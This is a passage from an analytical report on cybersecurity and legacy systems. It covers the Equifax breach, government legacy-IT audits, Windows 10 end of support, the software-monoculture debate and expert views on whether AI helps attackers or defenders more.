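|---|---|
| 7 March | Apache discloses the flaw |
| 8 March | The US government issues an alert |
| 10 March | Intruders find the flaw on Equifax's portal and confirm that they can run commands |
| Mid-March | Equifax scans its network but doesn't detect the flaw on the portal |
| 13 May | Attackers begin the intrusion in which they steal data |
| 29 July | Equifax discovers the attack |
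| 30 July | Equifax takes the portal offline |

Equifax passed the government's alert on to its system administrators, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have patched the portal never received the message. The company's scan a week later also missed the portal.

The first intruders got in two days after the alert, long before AI agents existed. They took no data, and GAO treats the later theft as a separate incident. An organisation that took 43 days to patch, the median in Verizon's latest data, would have closed the flaw on about 20 April. That would have been too late to prevent the first break-in but early enough to prevent the theft, unless the first intruders had left themselves another way in.

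The attackers then went unnoticed for about 76 days. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack, but a digital certificate it needed had expired about ten months before the breach. Encrypted traffic therefore passed through uninspected, including the connections the attackers used to send commands and remove data. Signs of the intrusion became visible after an administrator replaced the certificate.

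Equifax already owned the tools that should have caught the flaw and the theft. An AI agent might have noticed the gap in the mailing list or the expired certificate, but only if someone had connected it to the old portal and acted on its warnings. Equifax might not have acted, because it had not resolved the problems found in its own patching audit.

The portal was part of a system that Equifax had used since the 1970s, according to CIO Dive. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* says the company's complex, antiquated and custom-built systems made security especially challenging. The committee's full report, as quoted by IT World Canada, calls them "difficult to scan, patch, and modify".

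Weak management at Equifax seems at least as important as the age of the system, though age probably made the flaw harder to find and let the attackers get further. Struts was current software with a fix available, and a company with new systems can also let a mailing list or a certificate go out of date. The committee found that nobody at Equifax had clear authority over this work. Before the breach, the head of security reported to the chief legal officer, while the head of IT reported to the chief executive.

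### Legacy systems in government

UK government departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. They rated 63 of these red, meaning that operational and security problems were both likely and potentially serious. For 120 of the systems, or 53%, departments had no fully funded plan to fix the problems.

Money was part of the reason. In 2021 the government allocated £1.3 billion to departments for cybersecurity and legacy systems, but after January 2023 some departments cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities. The National Audit Office also reports that the government spent nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT budget in 2019 on keeping legacy systems running, which left less for replacing them.

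Staff were also scarce. In 2023–24, one in three cybersecurity jobs in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, and 70% of the specialist security architects in post were temporary. A temporary architect may leave before a long modernisation project finishes, taking much of their knowledge of the old system with them.

By January 2025, 28 public bodies had reported 319 legacy systems, about a quarter of them rated red, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. The number of systems had risen from 228, but this may only be because more bodies had reported, and departments assigned the ratings themselves. The government estimates that 28% of the public sector's IT is legacy technology. That percentage can only be rough, because MPs found that the government doesn't know how many legacy systems it has in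 total, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

DSIT suspended central reporting on legacy systems in 2025 because it was too much work for departments. According to Mian's letter, nobody had updated the 2024 data, which left out the NHS, the police and local councils. When a member of the House of Lords asked in April 2026 how much legacy technology departments had repaired or retired since January, the minister could not give a figure. The minister nevertheless called the trials of AI coding tools "extremely successful" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The government is considering wider use of AI for legacy repairs, but it has no current baseline for measuring whether this reduces the problem.

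The US audit gives more detail on individual systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 24 agencies to each name the three legacy systems they most needed to modernise. The agencies named 69, and GAO selected the 11 in greatest need.

| Agency | Age in years | Hardware and software supported? | Planned end of modernisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | No plan |
| Treasury (first system) | 59 | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
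| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Treasury (second system) | 51 | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | December 2028 |
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | 2031 |
| Transportation | 31 | No | 2030 |
| Commerce | 30 | Unknown | Dates for part of the work |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | September 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | No plan |
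| Interior | 23 | No | August 2027 |

Age and lack of support are separate problems. The 60-year-old Defense system is still supported, while the 23-year-old Interior system is not. The six supported systems average 49 years old, and the four unsupported ones average 34.

GAO scored the 69 systems on 16 characteristics, including age and support, and chose those with the worst scores. A fully supported system needed other serious faults, such as great age, to make the list. This alone could explain why the older systems on the list were better supported, so the pattern does not show that older systems usually are.

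Seven of the 11 systems had known vulnerabilities. The Environmental Protection Agency can't fix the vulnerabilities in its system without modernising it, and it plans to finish that work more than three years after the audit. Such plans often slip or take a long time. Of the ten systems that GAO identified in 2019 as most in need of modernisation, agencies had finished modernising three by February 2025.

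### Businesses, Windows 10 and network devices

Most private organisations don't have auditors who publish their weaknesses, so the evidence about them comes mainly from surveys and scans. According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 34% of UK businesses and 20% of charities have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. The earlier survey that Murphy and Stone cite put the figure for businesses at 32%, but a two-point difference between surveys of this size could easily be chance. The latest survey ran between August and December 2025, before the strongest AI models of 2026 came out.

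The figure for patching policies is better evidence of how many organisations manage patching deliberately than of how quickly they patch. A shop with two laptops that update themselves may be up to date without a written policy, while a manufacturer may exempt its oldest machines from its 14-day patching rule. Deliberate management matters most for equipment that doesn't update itself. Only 18% of businesses had audited their vulnerabilities in the previous year.

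Windows 10 gives a rough idea of how long organisations keep software after its maker ends normal support. Microsoft ended that support in October 2025, and nine months later 16.9% of Windows PCs still ran Windows 10, according to *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026). The figure comes from Lansweeper, which sells software for tracking IT equipment (*One in six Windows PCs still runs Windows 10*, TechSpot, 2026).

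DoNews' *Win11以68.6%份额居首，Win10回升至30.14%* (2026), an automatically written news brief, cites an estimate by the web-analytics company StatCounter that Windows 10's worldwide share in August was 30.14%, almost twice Lansweeper's 16.9%. StatCounter estimates shares from visits to websites, so it includes home computers. Lansweeper's customers are organisations that pay to keep an inventory. Organisations without one may well have more old machines, so the true share among organisations could be higher than 16.9%.

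Windows 10 use fell to a record low in StatCounter's September figures, according to WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026). Hale's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (2026) reports that users are moving mainly because staying on Windows 10 is getting more expensive. Some of the remaining machines still get fixes because their owners pay Microsoft for extended security updates. The usage figures don't separate these machines from the ones that get no fixes, which are far more exposed.

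Firewalls, routers and other devices at the edge of a network are a more urgent problem, because attackers can often reach them from the internet. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has published a warning that state-backed attackers use unsupported edge devices to get into networks and stay there. CISA has ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with such devices under Directive 26-02. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies have three months to identify which of their devices are on CISA's end-of-support list, a year to remove those whose support has already run out, and 18 months to deal with the rest.

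The directive sensibly requires agencies to make a list first, since an agency can't replace a firewall it has forgotten about. The directive also covers equipment and hosted services that contractors run for agencies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*. But a year is a long time to leave an unsupported device in place when attackers can exploit a known flaw within days. The directive doesn't bind hospitals, schools or companies outside federal contracts, and it covers only devices at the edge of a network.

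CISA's three-day deadline for fixing some flaws doesn't solve the problem of devices that no longer get patches. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* points out that such a deadline depends on a patch or another documented remedy being available. An agency with an unsupported device needs money to replace it.

### Do old systems suffer more break-ins?

These audits and surveys count old systems, and sometimes their flaws, but not the break-ins that result. The Windows 10 data come closest to measuring break-ins. Hale reports that the average Windows 10 device has about three times as many active known flaws as a Windows 11 device. But attackers never use most known flaws, so they don't necessarily break into Windows 10 devices three times as often.

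Organisations that are slow to replace Windows 10 may also be slow to update everything else, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the operating system. Moving one of these organisations to Windows 11 might not cut its flaws by two-thirds. An insurer that compared claims from customers with and without old equipment would have the same problem.

Differences in size can mislead even more. In the DSIT survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of micro businesses (those with fewer than ten employees). Yet large businesses were more likely to have every security control the survey asked about. They probably report more breaches because they are more attractive targets, have more staff for attackers to trick, and are better at noticing attacks. Simply comparing controls with breaches would therefore wrongly suggest that good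 security causes attacks. An organisation with old equipment and nobody watching it may report few breaches because it doesn't notice them.

Most of the attacks that businesses report also have little to do with old software. Among affected businesses, 51% noticed only phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages. A new laptop doesn't stop an employee from typing a password into a fake website. Only 3% of all businesses were victims of a cybercrime other than phishing, and the share that reported ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. Old software is therefore probably not the biggest security problem for many small businesses, though AI may change that by making technical break-ins easier.

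Old systems can make a successful attack more damaging, which a simple count of breaches doesn't show. The British Library was still rebuilding its IT systems a year after an attack in October 2023, and had put the directly attributable cost at £600,000 by March 2024. The National Audit Office says underinvestment in technology and security contributed to the severity of the attack.

A better test would follow the same organisations before and after a product loses support, and compare them with similar organisations that had already replaced it. Insurers could run this test using the end of Windows 10 support. They would need to know which customers bought extended updates, and to wait long enough for unfixed flaws to accumulate.

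### Old code and new code

Old code could easily contain fewer flaws than new code, though people often assume the opposite when they claim that old systems suffer most. If a program starts with 100 flaws, and its developers find and fix a tenth of the remaining ones each year without adding any, it has about 12 left after 20 years. A newly written replacement might start with 100 again.

A copy of the old program that was never updated still has all 100 flaws, and attackers can learn about 88 of them by studying the fixes. It is much more dangerous than the maintained copy, even though the code in both dates from the same year, and the danger grows with each new fix because attackers can study that too.

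The evidence on flaw rates is limited. Murphy and Stone cite a 2010 study by Clark and colleagues that linked legacy code and reused code to a higher rate of identified vulnerabilities. But the number of flaws people identify depends partly on how hard they look. Code that appears in many products gets more attention from attackers and researchers, so it may have a higher rate of identified flaws even if it was no worse to begin with.

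AI found 15- and 20-year-old bugs in Firefox, which shows that maintenance doesn't remove everything. But a few old bugs can't show whether old code is worse than new code. To find out, researchers would have to search both equally thoroughly and count the flaws by the age of the code.

### Rare and custom-built systems

The NCSC's March findings suggest that unusual systems may have some protection from AI because models have less training data about them. But a model that lacks the training data to attack an obscure system probably can't repair it safely either, so the owner gets less help from AI with reading the code, writing tests and predicting what an update will break.

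An organisation that wrote its own software may have an advantage over an attacker, because it can give a model the source code and old manuals, whereas an attacker usually has to work from outside. DEFRA's trial suggests that giving a model these materials can help a great deal. An organisation does not have this advantage if it has lost the code or never had it, as is common with equipment from a vendor.

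Companies that build their own software also have to fix its flaws themselves, whereas the maker of a popular product writes one fix for all its customers. Graeme Payne, a former Equifax technology executive, told congressional investigators that the company could not simply buy a system for handling disputes and had to build one. Only Equifax could therefore fix flaws in the code it had written for that system.

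Rarity and age are separate problems. A two-year-old program that one contractor wrote for one hospital can be harder to repair than a 50-year-old system that still has a maintenance team and a supplier. Old systems are often rare as well, because organisations customise their systems over the years and buy other organisations with systems of their own. Equifax's difficulties followed several acquisitions, and mergers had complicated the systems at some of the hospitals that WannaCry infected.

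### Protecting what nobody can patch

An owner can reduce the danger from an unpatched system by limiting which other machines can reach it. Full isolation disconnects the system, while segmentation still lets it communicate with the few machines it needs.

Proper segmentation could have confined the Equifax attackers to three databases instead of 51, though it would not have fixed the flaw in Struts. The dispute portal needed only three databases, but nothing separated these from the others. From the portal, the attackers reached a store of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to get into 48 unrelated databases. They could run about 9,000 queries across the databases because Equifax had not limited how often anyone could query them.

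Encrypting the passwords and limiting the number of queries would also have helped. None of these measures requires a patch for the old system, so owners of unsupported equipment can use them too.

It is hard to tell how many organisations isolate their old systems. The UK government's main security checks, GovAssure, left out legacy systems because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them. According to the National Audit Office, the government therefore has no detailed assessment of how well departments have isolated these systems. A red-rated system behind strict barriers could be safer than an ordinary one on an open network, but the published ratings don't show this difference.

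The DSIT survey suggests that many businesses don't segment their networks. Only 38% have separate Wi-Fi networks for staff and visitors, one of the simplest forms of segmentation, although some very small businesses may have no visitors who need one. 74% have firewalls covering their whole network, but a firewall around the network doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside from reaching the old machines.

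Isolation also depends on equipment that itself needs maintenance. Organisations usually separate networks with firewalls and routers, which are among the devices that state-backed attackers target when support ends. A hospital that puts an old scanner behind an equally neglected firewall gains little. If the budget can't cover replacing both, replacing the firewall first may make sense, because one new firewall can protect many old machines.

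Barriers also weaken over time. Staff may open a connection so that a supplier can make a repair remotely or a new program can get data from the old machine, then forget to close it. The supermarkets' refrigeration controllers showed how dangerous an open connection can be, and AISI's industrial range showed that a model can sometimes get from an office network to the equipment behind it. So someone has to keep checking which machines can still reach the old one. Current AI tools may be good at this, because it mostly involves reading the settings of modern network equipment and doesn't require understanding the old machine's code.

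## Whether small, uniform systems adopt new defences faster

Much of the work that delays a fix grows with the number of different systems an organisation has. An organisation with a uniform stack (systems built from few components, configured alike and updated through one process) should therefore be able to install fixes and adopt new AI tools sooner. No published study seems to have tested this whole claim, though there is evidence on parts of it. But uniformity also means that one flaw can affect every machine at once.

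### Counting configurations

Suppose a tester needs half a day to test a fix on each configuration. Five testers would finish in half a day at an organisation with five configurations, and in four working weeks at one with 200.

The gap is usually smaller for any single fix, because a flaw in one program affects only the configurations that run it. If 20 of the 200 configurations run it, testing takes 10 staff-days. But an organisation with 200 configurations probably runs many more products, each with its own fixes.

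Having more configurations also makes an update more likely to break something. If an update has an independent 1% chance of causing a problem on each configuration, the chance of at least one problem is about 5% with five configurations and 87% with 200. An organisation with 200 configurations that waits until an update works on all of them will therefore install most updates late.

Small, uniform systems also make it easier to keep track of machines and approve updates. The software that manages a set of identical laptops already keeps a list of them, and the person who runs that software may be able to approve an update without asking anyone else.

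The same arithmetic applies to new AI tools. Suppose it takes three days to connect an AI testing tool to one configuration, and the tool then cuts testing from half a day to a tenth of a day.

| | 5 configurations | 200 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the tool | 15 staff-days | 600 staff-days |
| Testing one fix without the tool | 2.5 staff-days | 100 staff-days |
| Testing one fix with the tool | 0.5 staff-days | 20 staff-days |
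| Fixes needed to repay the effort | 8 | 8 |

The varied organisation saves far more work per fix, and both organisations recover the work of setting up the tool after the same number of fixes. But the varied one must first find 600 staff-days for setup, probably from a team that is already behind. Variety therefore delays adoption most where the tool would save the most work. AI agents that could connect themselves to unfamiliar systems would reduce this disadvantage.

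### Three properties that people run together

The claim is often about organisations that are small, uniform and modern, like a ten-person consultancy with new laptops and cloud email, but these properties don't always go together.

| Organisation | Small | Uniform | Modern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy with identical new laptops | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dental practice with an X-ray machine that needs an old version of Windows | Yes | No | Partly |
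| Start-up that has signed up for dozens of new cloud services | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retail chain with 10,000 identical 15-year-old tills | No | Yes | No |
| Technology company with one managed system for all its servers | No | Yes | Yes |

Only uniformity directly reduces the number of configurations to test. Being small helps mainly because fewer people have to agree, and because small organisations tend to have fewer kinds of system. Modern software helps because its maker still issues fixes, which the software can often install by itself. The retail chain could test a fix for its tills in half a day, but that doesn't help if the maker has stopped writing fixes.

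### Small organisations are mostly behind

Survey data don't support the idea that small organisations adopt AI security tools faster. ISC2 (2025), a professional association for cybersecurity staff, found that 30% of respondents' teams had integrated such tools.

| Employees | Actively using AI security tools |
|---|---|
| 1–99 | 20% |
| 100–499 | 33% |
| 500–2,499 | 20% |
| 2,500–9,999 | 33% |
| More than 10,000 | 37% |

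The largest organisations are ahead, but use doesn't rise steadily with size. The variation among mid-sized organisations may be partly chance, because ISC2 surveyed only 436 people. If they were split evenly, each of the five size groups would have about 87 people, and a share of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight points. ITPro's *Despite the hype, cybersecurity teams are still taking a cautious approach* reports that 23% of respondents in the smallest organisations had no plans even to evaluate the tools. Among all respondents, 10% had no clear plans to integrate them.

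The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) also found that organisations with higher revenue used more AI for security. It put overall adoption at 77%, far above ISC2's 30%. Its survey question was probably broader, since the most common use was detecting phishing, which many email services now do with AI.

Surveys like these may undercount the use of AI defences at small organisations. If an email provider switches on an AI filter for all its customers, a small company gets the new defence immediately, but its owner may not know and would answer "no" when asked whether the company uses one. The surveys also record who uses a tool, not how soon they adopted it or whether it stopped any attacks. And they don't record how varied each respondent's systems are, so they can't show whether small organisations with uniform systems adopt tools quickly even if small organisations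 in general lag behind.

A shortage of skills probably explains part of the lag. In the Forum's survey, 46% of small organisations said they lacked security skills, compared with 29% of large ones, and small organisations were twice as likely to describe their resilience as insufficient. Eurostat (2025) reports that 73% of large EU businesses trained staff in computing skills in 2024, compared with 21% of small and medium-sized ones. Part of that difference arises because a company with more employees is more likely to train at least one of them.

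Lack of staff can cancel the advantage of having few configurations. The 2.5 staff-days of testing take five weeks if the only person who can do it has half a day a week to spare. A large company with 200 configurations and 20 testers would finish its 100 staff-days in one week. Large organisations can also spread the cost of expertise over more employees. A security programme that costs $1 million a year comes to $50 per employee at a company of 20,000 people and $20,000 per employee at a company of 50.

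Having money doesn't guarantee that an organisation will adopt new defences quickly, as Equifax's unused tools showed. But a large organisation with old systems can at least hire people who know them, whereas a small one may depend on a contractor who visits once a month.

### Access to the strongest models

Small organisations may also have trouble getting the best AI. In June 2026, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reported that high costs and changing rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized businesses to use the most advanced American models consistently.

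The rules changed several times that month. On 9 June, Anthropic announced the first public release of a model in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The Trump administration shut down access to Mythos 5, then let Anthropic offer it again to a limited group of government-approved organisations. It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. A company with 50 employees usually doesn't have the staff that a big bank has to apply for access and switch suppliers when the rules change.

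The people Axios interviewed thought this mattered less than it seemed. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, said companies without Mythos could run an ordinary GPT, Claude or Gemini model on their code and still find an alarming number of flaws. The security company AISLE, which combines its own models with adapted open-source ones, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Model Fight Spurs Industry to Hedge AI Defensive Bets* (2026) reported in July that companies without access to the restricted models were trying AI agents and open-source models instead.

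The curl result is good evidence that specialists can do well without the strongest model. It is weaker evidence about a small business, which has no specialists to build such a system. It also doesn't show which of the two approaches is better, because AISLE and the users of Mythos Preview may have put very different amounts of effort into curl.

Most small businesses have little code of their own to search for flaws. They depend on the makers of their software to find and fix flaws, so a small accountancy firm may benefit more from Microsoft's access to a strong model than from its own. The firm needs to install the fixes. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC similarly told Axios that companies should concentrate on basics such as managing vulnerabilities and controlling who can log in, with or without the newest models.

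Axios also cites Verizon's 2026 figures, in which at least one in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. About a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability. Cheaper models are probably good enough for most basic security work, but companies still need someone to do it.

### What the evidence says about uniform systems

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how uniform an organisation's systems are, so it is hard to test whether uniform systems adopt new defences faster. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* notes that people rely on intuition to identify a monoculture (an environment where nearly everything runs the same software).

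The study closest to this question, *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020), examined who made IT decisions at 504 American universities over four years. Universities that made these decisions centrally had fewer breaches, and the difference was largest where systems were most varied. Maryland Smith (2020), the business school where the research took place, describes varied systems as an assortment of platforms, applications and vendors.

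This supports the part of the mechanism about agreement, since one central office can order an update without persuading 20 departments. It doesn't show that uniform universities were safer. Organisations that can't replace their varied systems soon may still benefit from centralising decisions first. But universities chose their own arrangements, and those with central control may have differed in other ways, such as having stricter managers.

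### What the evidence says about modern systems

There is better evidence that modern systems are safer. *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks* (Pang and Tanriverdi, 2017, last revised 2021) studied US federal agencies and found that those with more legacy systems had more security incidents. Each additional percentage point of the IT budget spent on modernisation was associated with 5.6% fewer incidents. Agencies that moved old systems to the cloud also had fewer incidents.

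Pang and Tanriverdi conclude that obscurity gives old systems little protection. Their data can't prove that modernisation prevented the incidents, because a well-run agency may both modernise and avoid attacks. But modern systems probably detect more incidents than old ones, which would make the true benefit larger than it looks. The study came before AI agents and didn't measure how quickly agencies adopted new defences.

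Vendor surveys have found similar results. The polling company YouGov surveyed more than 4,800 IT, security and privacy professionals in mid-2020 for Cisco's *The 2021 Security Outcomes Study* (2020). Those whose organisations regularly replaced old technology before it failed were 12.7 percentage points more likely to report a successful security programme. Those whose technologies worked well together were about 11 points more likely to do so. Having enough money for security made no significant difference to overall success.

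Cisco sells the kind of technology that did best in the survey, and it acknowledges in its report that the finding looks "suspiciously convenient". Respondents didn't know Cisco was involved, though, and an outside institute analysed the answers. A bigger problem is that the same people rated both their practices and their success, so a manager who thinks well of the organisation will tend to score both highly. The survey also counted outcomes such as keeping up with business growth as success, and that outcome was the one most strongly linked to replacing technology. The survey is useful mainly as a record of what security staff believed before AI agents existed.

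Cisco's follow-up a year later is more relevant to speed. Organisations with cloud-based systems were more than twice as likely to replace technology regularly as those with older systems, according to Cisco (2021). Buying mainly from one vendor doubled the chance of having well-integrated technology, and integrated security tools were seven times more likely to reach a high level of automation, according to Cisco's *Security Outcomes Study*. These results fit the claim that uniform and modern systems are easier to automate, but they have the same weaknesses as the first survey, and Cisco, as a large vendor, has an interest in customers buying from one supplier.

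### The monoculture debate

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues made the main objection to uniformity before any of these surveys, arguing in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance was a danger to society. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the US in 2002, so an attack that worked on one computer worked on nearly all of them. Self-spreading programs such as Slammer could cross the world because the next machine was very likely to run the same software.

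Geer and colleagues pointed out that spare machines don't protect against attacks on a flaw that all the machines share. A hospital with a backup server is protected if the first one breaks by chance, but an attacker can take over both if they have the same flaw. They compared using a mix of operating systems to a farmer growing more than one crop, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government.

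The Computer & Communications Industry Association published the report. The association had campaigned against Microsoft in the company's antitrust cases, but it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Their argument doesn't depend on Microsoft being careless, since any equally dominant product would carry the same risk.

Running the same software worldwide doesn't guarantee that flaws are fixed quickly. When the Slammer worm spread, a fix for the flaw it used had been out for six months. Ordinary users often didn't understand updates, and operators of critical systems didn't dare install them without long tests. Similarly, the schools hit in the 2026 PaperCut campaign ran a popular product whose fix was already out.

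Birman and Schneider (2009) replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that this picture was too simple. They had worked out much of their reasoning at a 2007 workshop on the US Air Force's plan to run nearly the same software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit.

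| Kind of attack | What it uses | Effect of making all machines alike |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | A mistake in how someone set up the machine | Helps the defender, because experts can perfect one setup |
| Technology attack | A flaw in the software itself | Helps the attacker, because every machine has the flaw |
| Trust attack | Machines that trust one another too much | Helps the defender, because variety gives an intruder more ways in |

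In a trust attack, an intruder exploits the fact that machines on a network trust one another, and so needs to break into only one of them. A network with ten kinds of machine has ten sets of flaws, and the intruder can pick the easiest to exploit.

Birman and Schneider recommended a single standard setup, with automated diversity to protect against technology attacks. In automated diversity, a tool randomly rearranges the inner workings of each copy of a program, such as where it keeps its data in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack written for one copy will then probably fail on another, so the owner gets much of the benefit of variety without managing 200 different products. Windows Vista already did this kind of rearranging for the operating system.

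The protection works only with some probability, and it often turns a takeover into a crash. A crash is much better than a theft of records, but for a hospital in the middle of an operation it could be just as bad as a takeover. The workshop participants had no data on how common each kind of attack was, though they believed that configuration attacks were the most frequent. Their case for a standard setup also deliberately left out how uniformity helps with installing patches, which is its most important advantage when attackers move quickly.

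Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later changed his mind in part. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still considered monocultures dangerous, but argued that two operating systems give little more protection than one and require more expertise, and that one system locked down by experts is safer than two set up by less skilled staff. Machines with the same operating system also differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. The Storm worm, another self-spreading program, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

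AI may make a second operating system cheaper to maintain, which would weaken Schneier's point about cost. But it also makes a second exploit cheaper to develop, so each extra operating system may protect less than it did in 2010.

### When faster repair outweighs shared exposure

To see the trade-off an organisation makes by running one system instead of two, suppose each system has a 10% chance per year of an attack that hits every machine running it, and that attacks on different systems are independent.

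| Machines hit in a year | One system | Two systems, half the machines each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 81% |
| Half | – | 18% |
| All | 10% | 1% |

The average share of machines hit is 10% with one system or two. With two systems, a break-in is almost twice as likely, but losing everything is a tenth as likely. If an intruder can spread from either half to the other, however, the chance of losing everything is 19% with two systems, compared with 10% with one.

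Now suppose that having one system lets the organisation patch fast enough to halve its risk to 5%, while the risk to each of the two systems stays at 10%. If losing every machine costs k times as much as losing half, and the two halves are properly separated, one system has the lower average cost when

0.05k < 0.18 + 0.01k

which means that k must be below 4.5. If patching is no faster, one system has the lower cost only when k is below 2.

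Recovery time suggests that k is often above 2. If a team can restore 50 machines a day, an organisation that loses 1,000 machines loses 10,000 machine-days of use. One that loses 500 loses 2,500 machine-days, a quarter as much, because half as many machines wait half as long on average. With k at 4, the uniform organisation is better off if it patches quickly and worse off if it doesn't. Identical machines may be quicker to restore from one tested copy, which would lower k. For a hospital that has to turn ambulances away when everything fails, k could be much higher than 4.5. Such a hospital would need offline backups and a way to continue urgent care before relying on a single system.

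Faster patching helps only after a fix exists. The uniform organisation has the same 10% risk from a zero-day as before, so its advantage depends on how many attacks come after the fix is released. Those attacks can be very large, as with WannaCry and the main PaperCut campaign.

A shared update process or provider can also fail without an attacker. The World Economic Forum describes how a configuration mistake at Amazon's cloud service disrupted thousands of organisations in October 2025. Updating a few machines first and waiting a few hours before updating the rest would catch many faulty updates and delay new defences only slightly.

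Uniformity is most dangerous when support has ended. If a supermarket chain has the same unsupported refrigeration controller in every shop, one flaw can expose them all, and the manufacturer will not issue a patch to fix them quickly. A firewall maker whose products all contain the same old version of PHP puts its customers in a similar position until it sends out an update. These owners may be better off with some variety, or at least with each shop's equipment on a separate network.

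An industry can be varied even if each organisation in it is uniform. Geer and colleagues' 50% limit applied to whole industries, so half of a country's hospitals could use only one operating system and the other half only a different one. Each hospital would still test every fix on few configurations, and a flaw in one operating system couldn't stop every hospital. This would be hard to arrange because scanners and medical software often work with only one operating system. Hospitals on different systems may also still depend on the same cloud provider.

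## Expert and official assessments, and the case for giving defenders a head start

Several expert panels and government agencies considered in 2026 whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Those that took a view mostly expect attackers to gain first and think defenders could do better later, though much of this is forecast. The main proposal for getting through the early period safely is to give defenders each new model before anyone else has it.

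### Findings and forecasts

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international panel of experts and published in February, left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. In March the NCSC was more hopeful about defenders. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes a post that AISI and the NCSC wrote together on how organisations can keep an advantage as models improve. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of notes on the post, gives as reasons that defenders control their own systems and can share what they learn.

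The NCSC made this advantage conditional on basics such as an accurate inventory and good logs. It also expected AI to help attackers scale up faster against "soft" targets than hard ones. A hospital that doesn't know which machines it has therefore has little reason for optimism, even under this fairly hopeful assessment. In a later post, quoted by FutureScot, the NCSC warned that frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers.

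The National Academies expect attackers to have the advantage at first, but note that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends. Their consultation contains no formal findings or recommendations. On 22 June the heads of six agencies from the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning, the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026). They expect AI to improve defence over time, but don't say which side will gain more.

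| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The best model completes nearly six times as many attack steps as the best one 18 months earlier | NCSC, March | AISI's tests |
| Defenders can keep an advantage if their basic security is good | NCSC, March | Argument about who controls the network |
| Attackers will probably gain more in the near term | National Academies | Reasoning about which tasks AI speeds up |
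| AI could make defence fundamentally stronger later | National Academies | Forecast that depends on sustained investment |
| Frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations within months | Five Eyes agencies | No published data |

Only the first row is a measurement. The assessments also overlap, since AISI ran the tests behind the NCSC's post and the head of the NCSC signed the Five Eyes statement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each body had studied the question separately.

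An older NCSC forecast, covering the years to 2027, shows how hard this is. In it, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would soon make full use of AI in advanced operations, and that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. The second prediction fits the PaperCut attacker, who ran a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's agent software. The first may still be technically right, because that attacker exploited flaws that already had a published fix. But a school's IT staff could easily have been reassured by it.

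The agencies agree most closely on old technology. The Five Eyes agencies call unsupported systems "strategic liabilities" and want leaders to isolate any system that doesn't need to be exposed. The NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches and, according to The Record, has warned that some legacy technology may no longer be viable if nobody can secure it. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, criticised organisations for failing to replace old systems, according to ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*.

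Horne also thinks AI bug-finding could have a positive effect in the long term if technology suppliers use the tools (Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*). That won't help owners of unsupported equipment.

### The case for a head start

Reporting a flaw privately gives defenders less of a head start now that attackers can use AI to find the same flaw. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies could restore that head start by letting defenders use a new model while attackers still have the previous one.

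The model is a game with three players. An AI company moves first and chooses how many weeks defenders will have the new model to themselves. A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three flaws for 48 weeks. Each week, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Owners then install the patch over nine weeks. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it.

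If a step has probability κ of succeeding each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview has a 31% weekly chance of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of writing an exploit for it. An attacker with that model therefore needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

The same calculation for other models, with one week added for releasing the patch, gives these averages for a single flaw. They don't account for the possibility that attackers study the patch.

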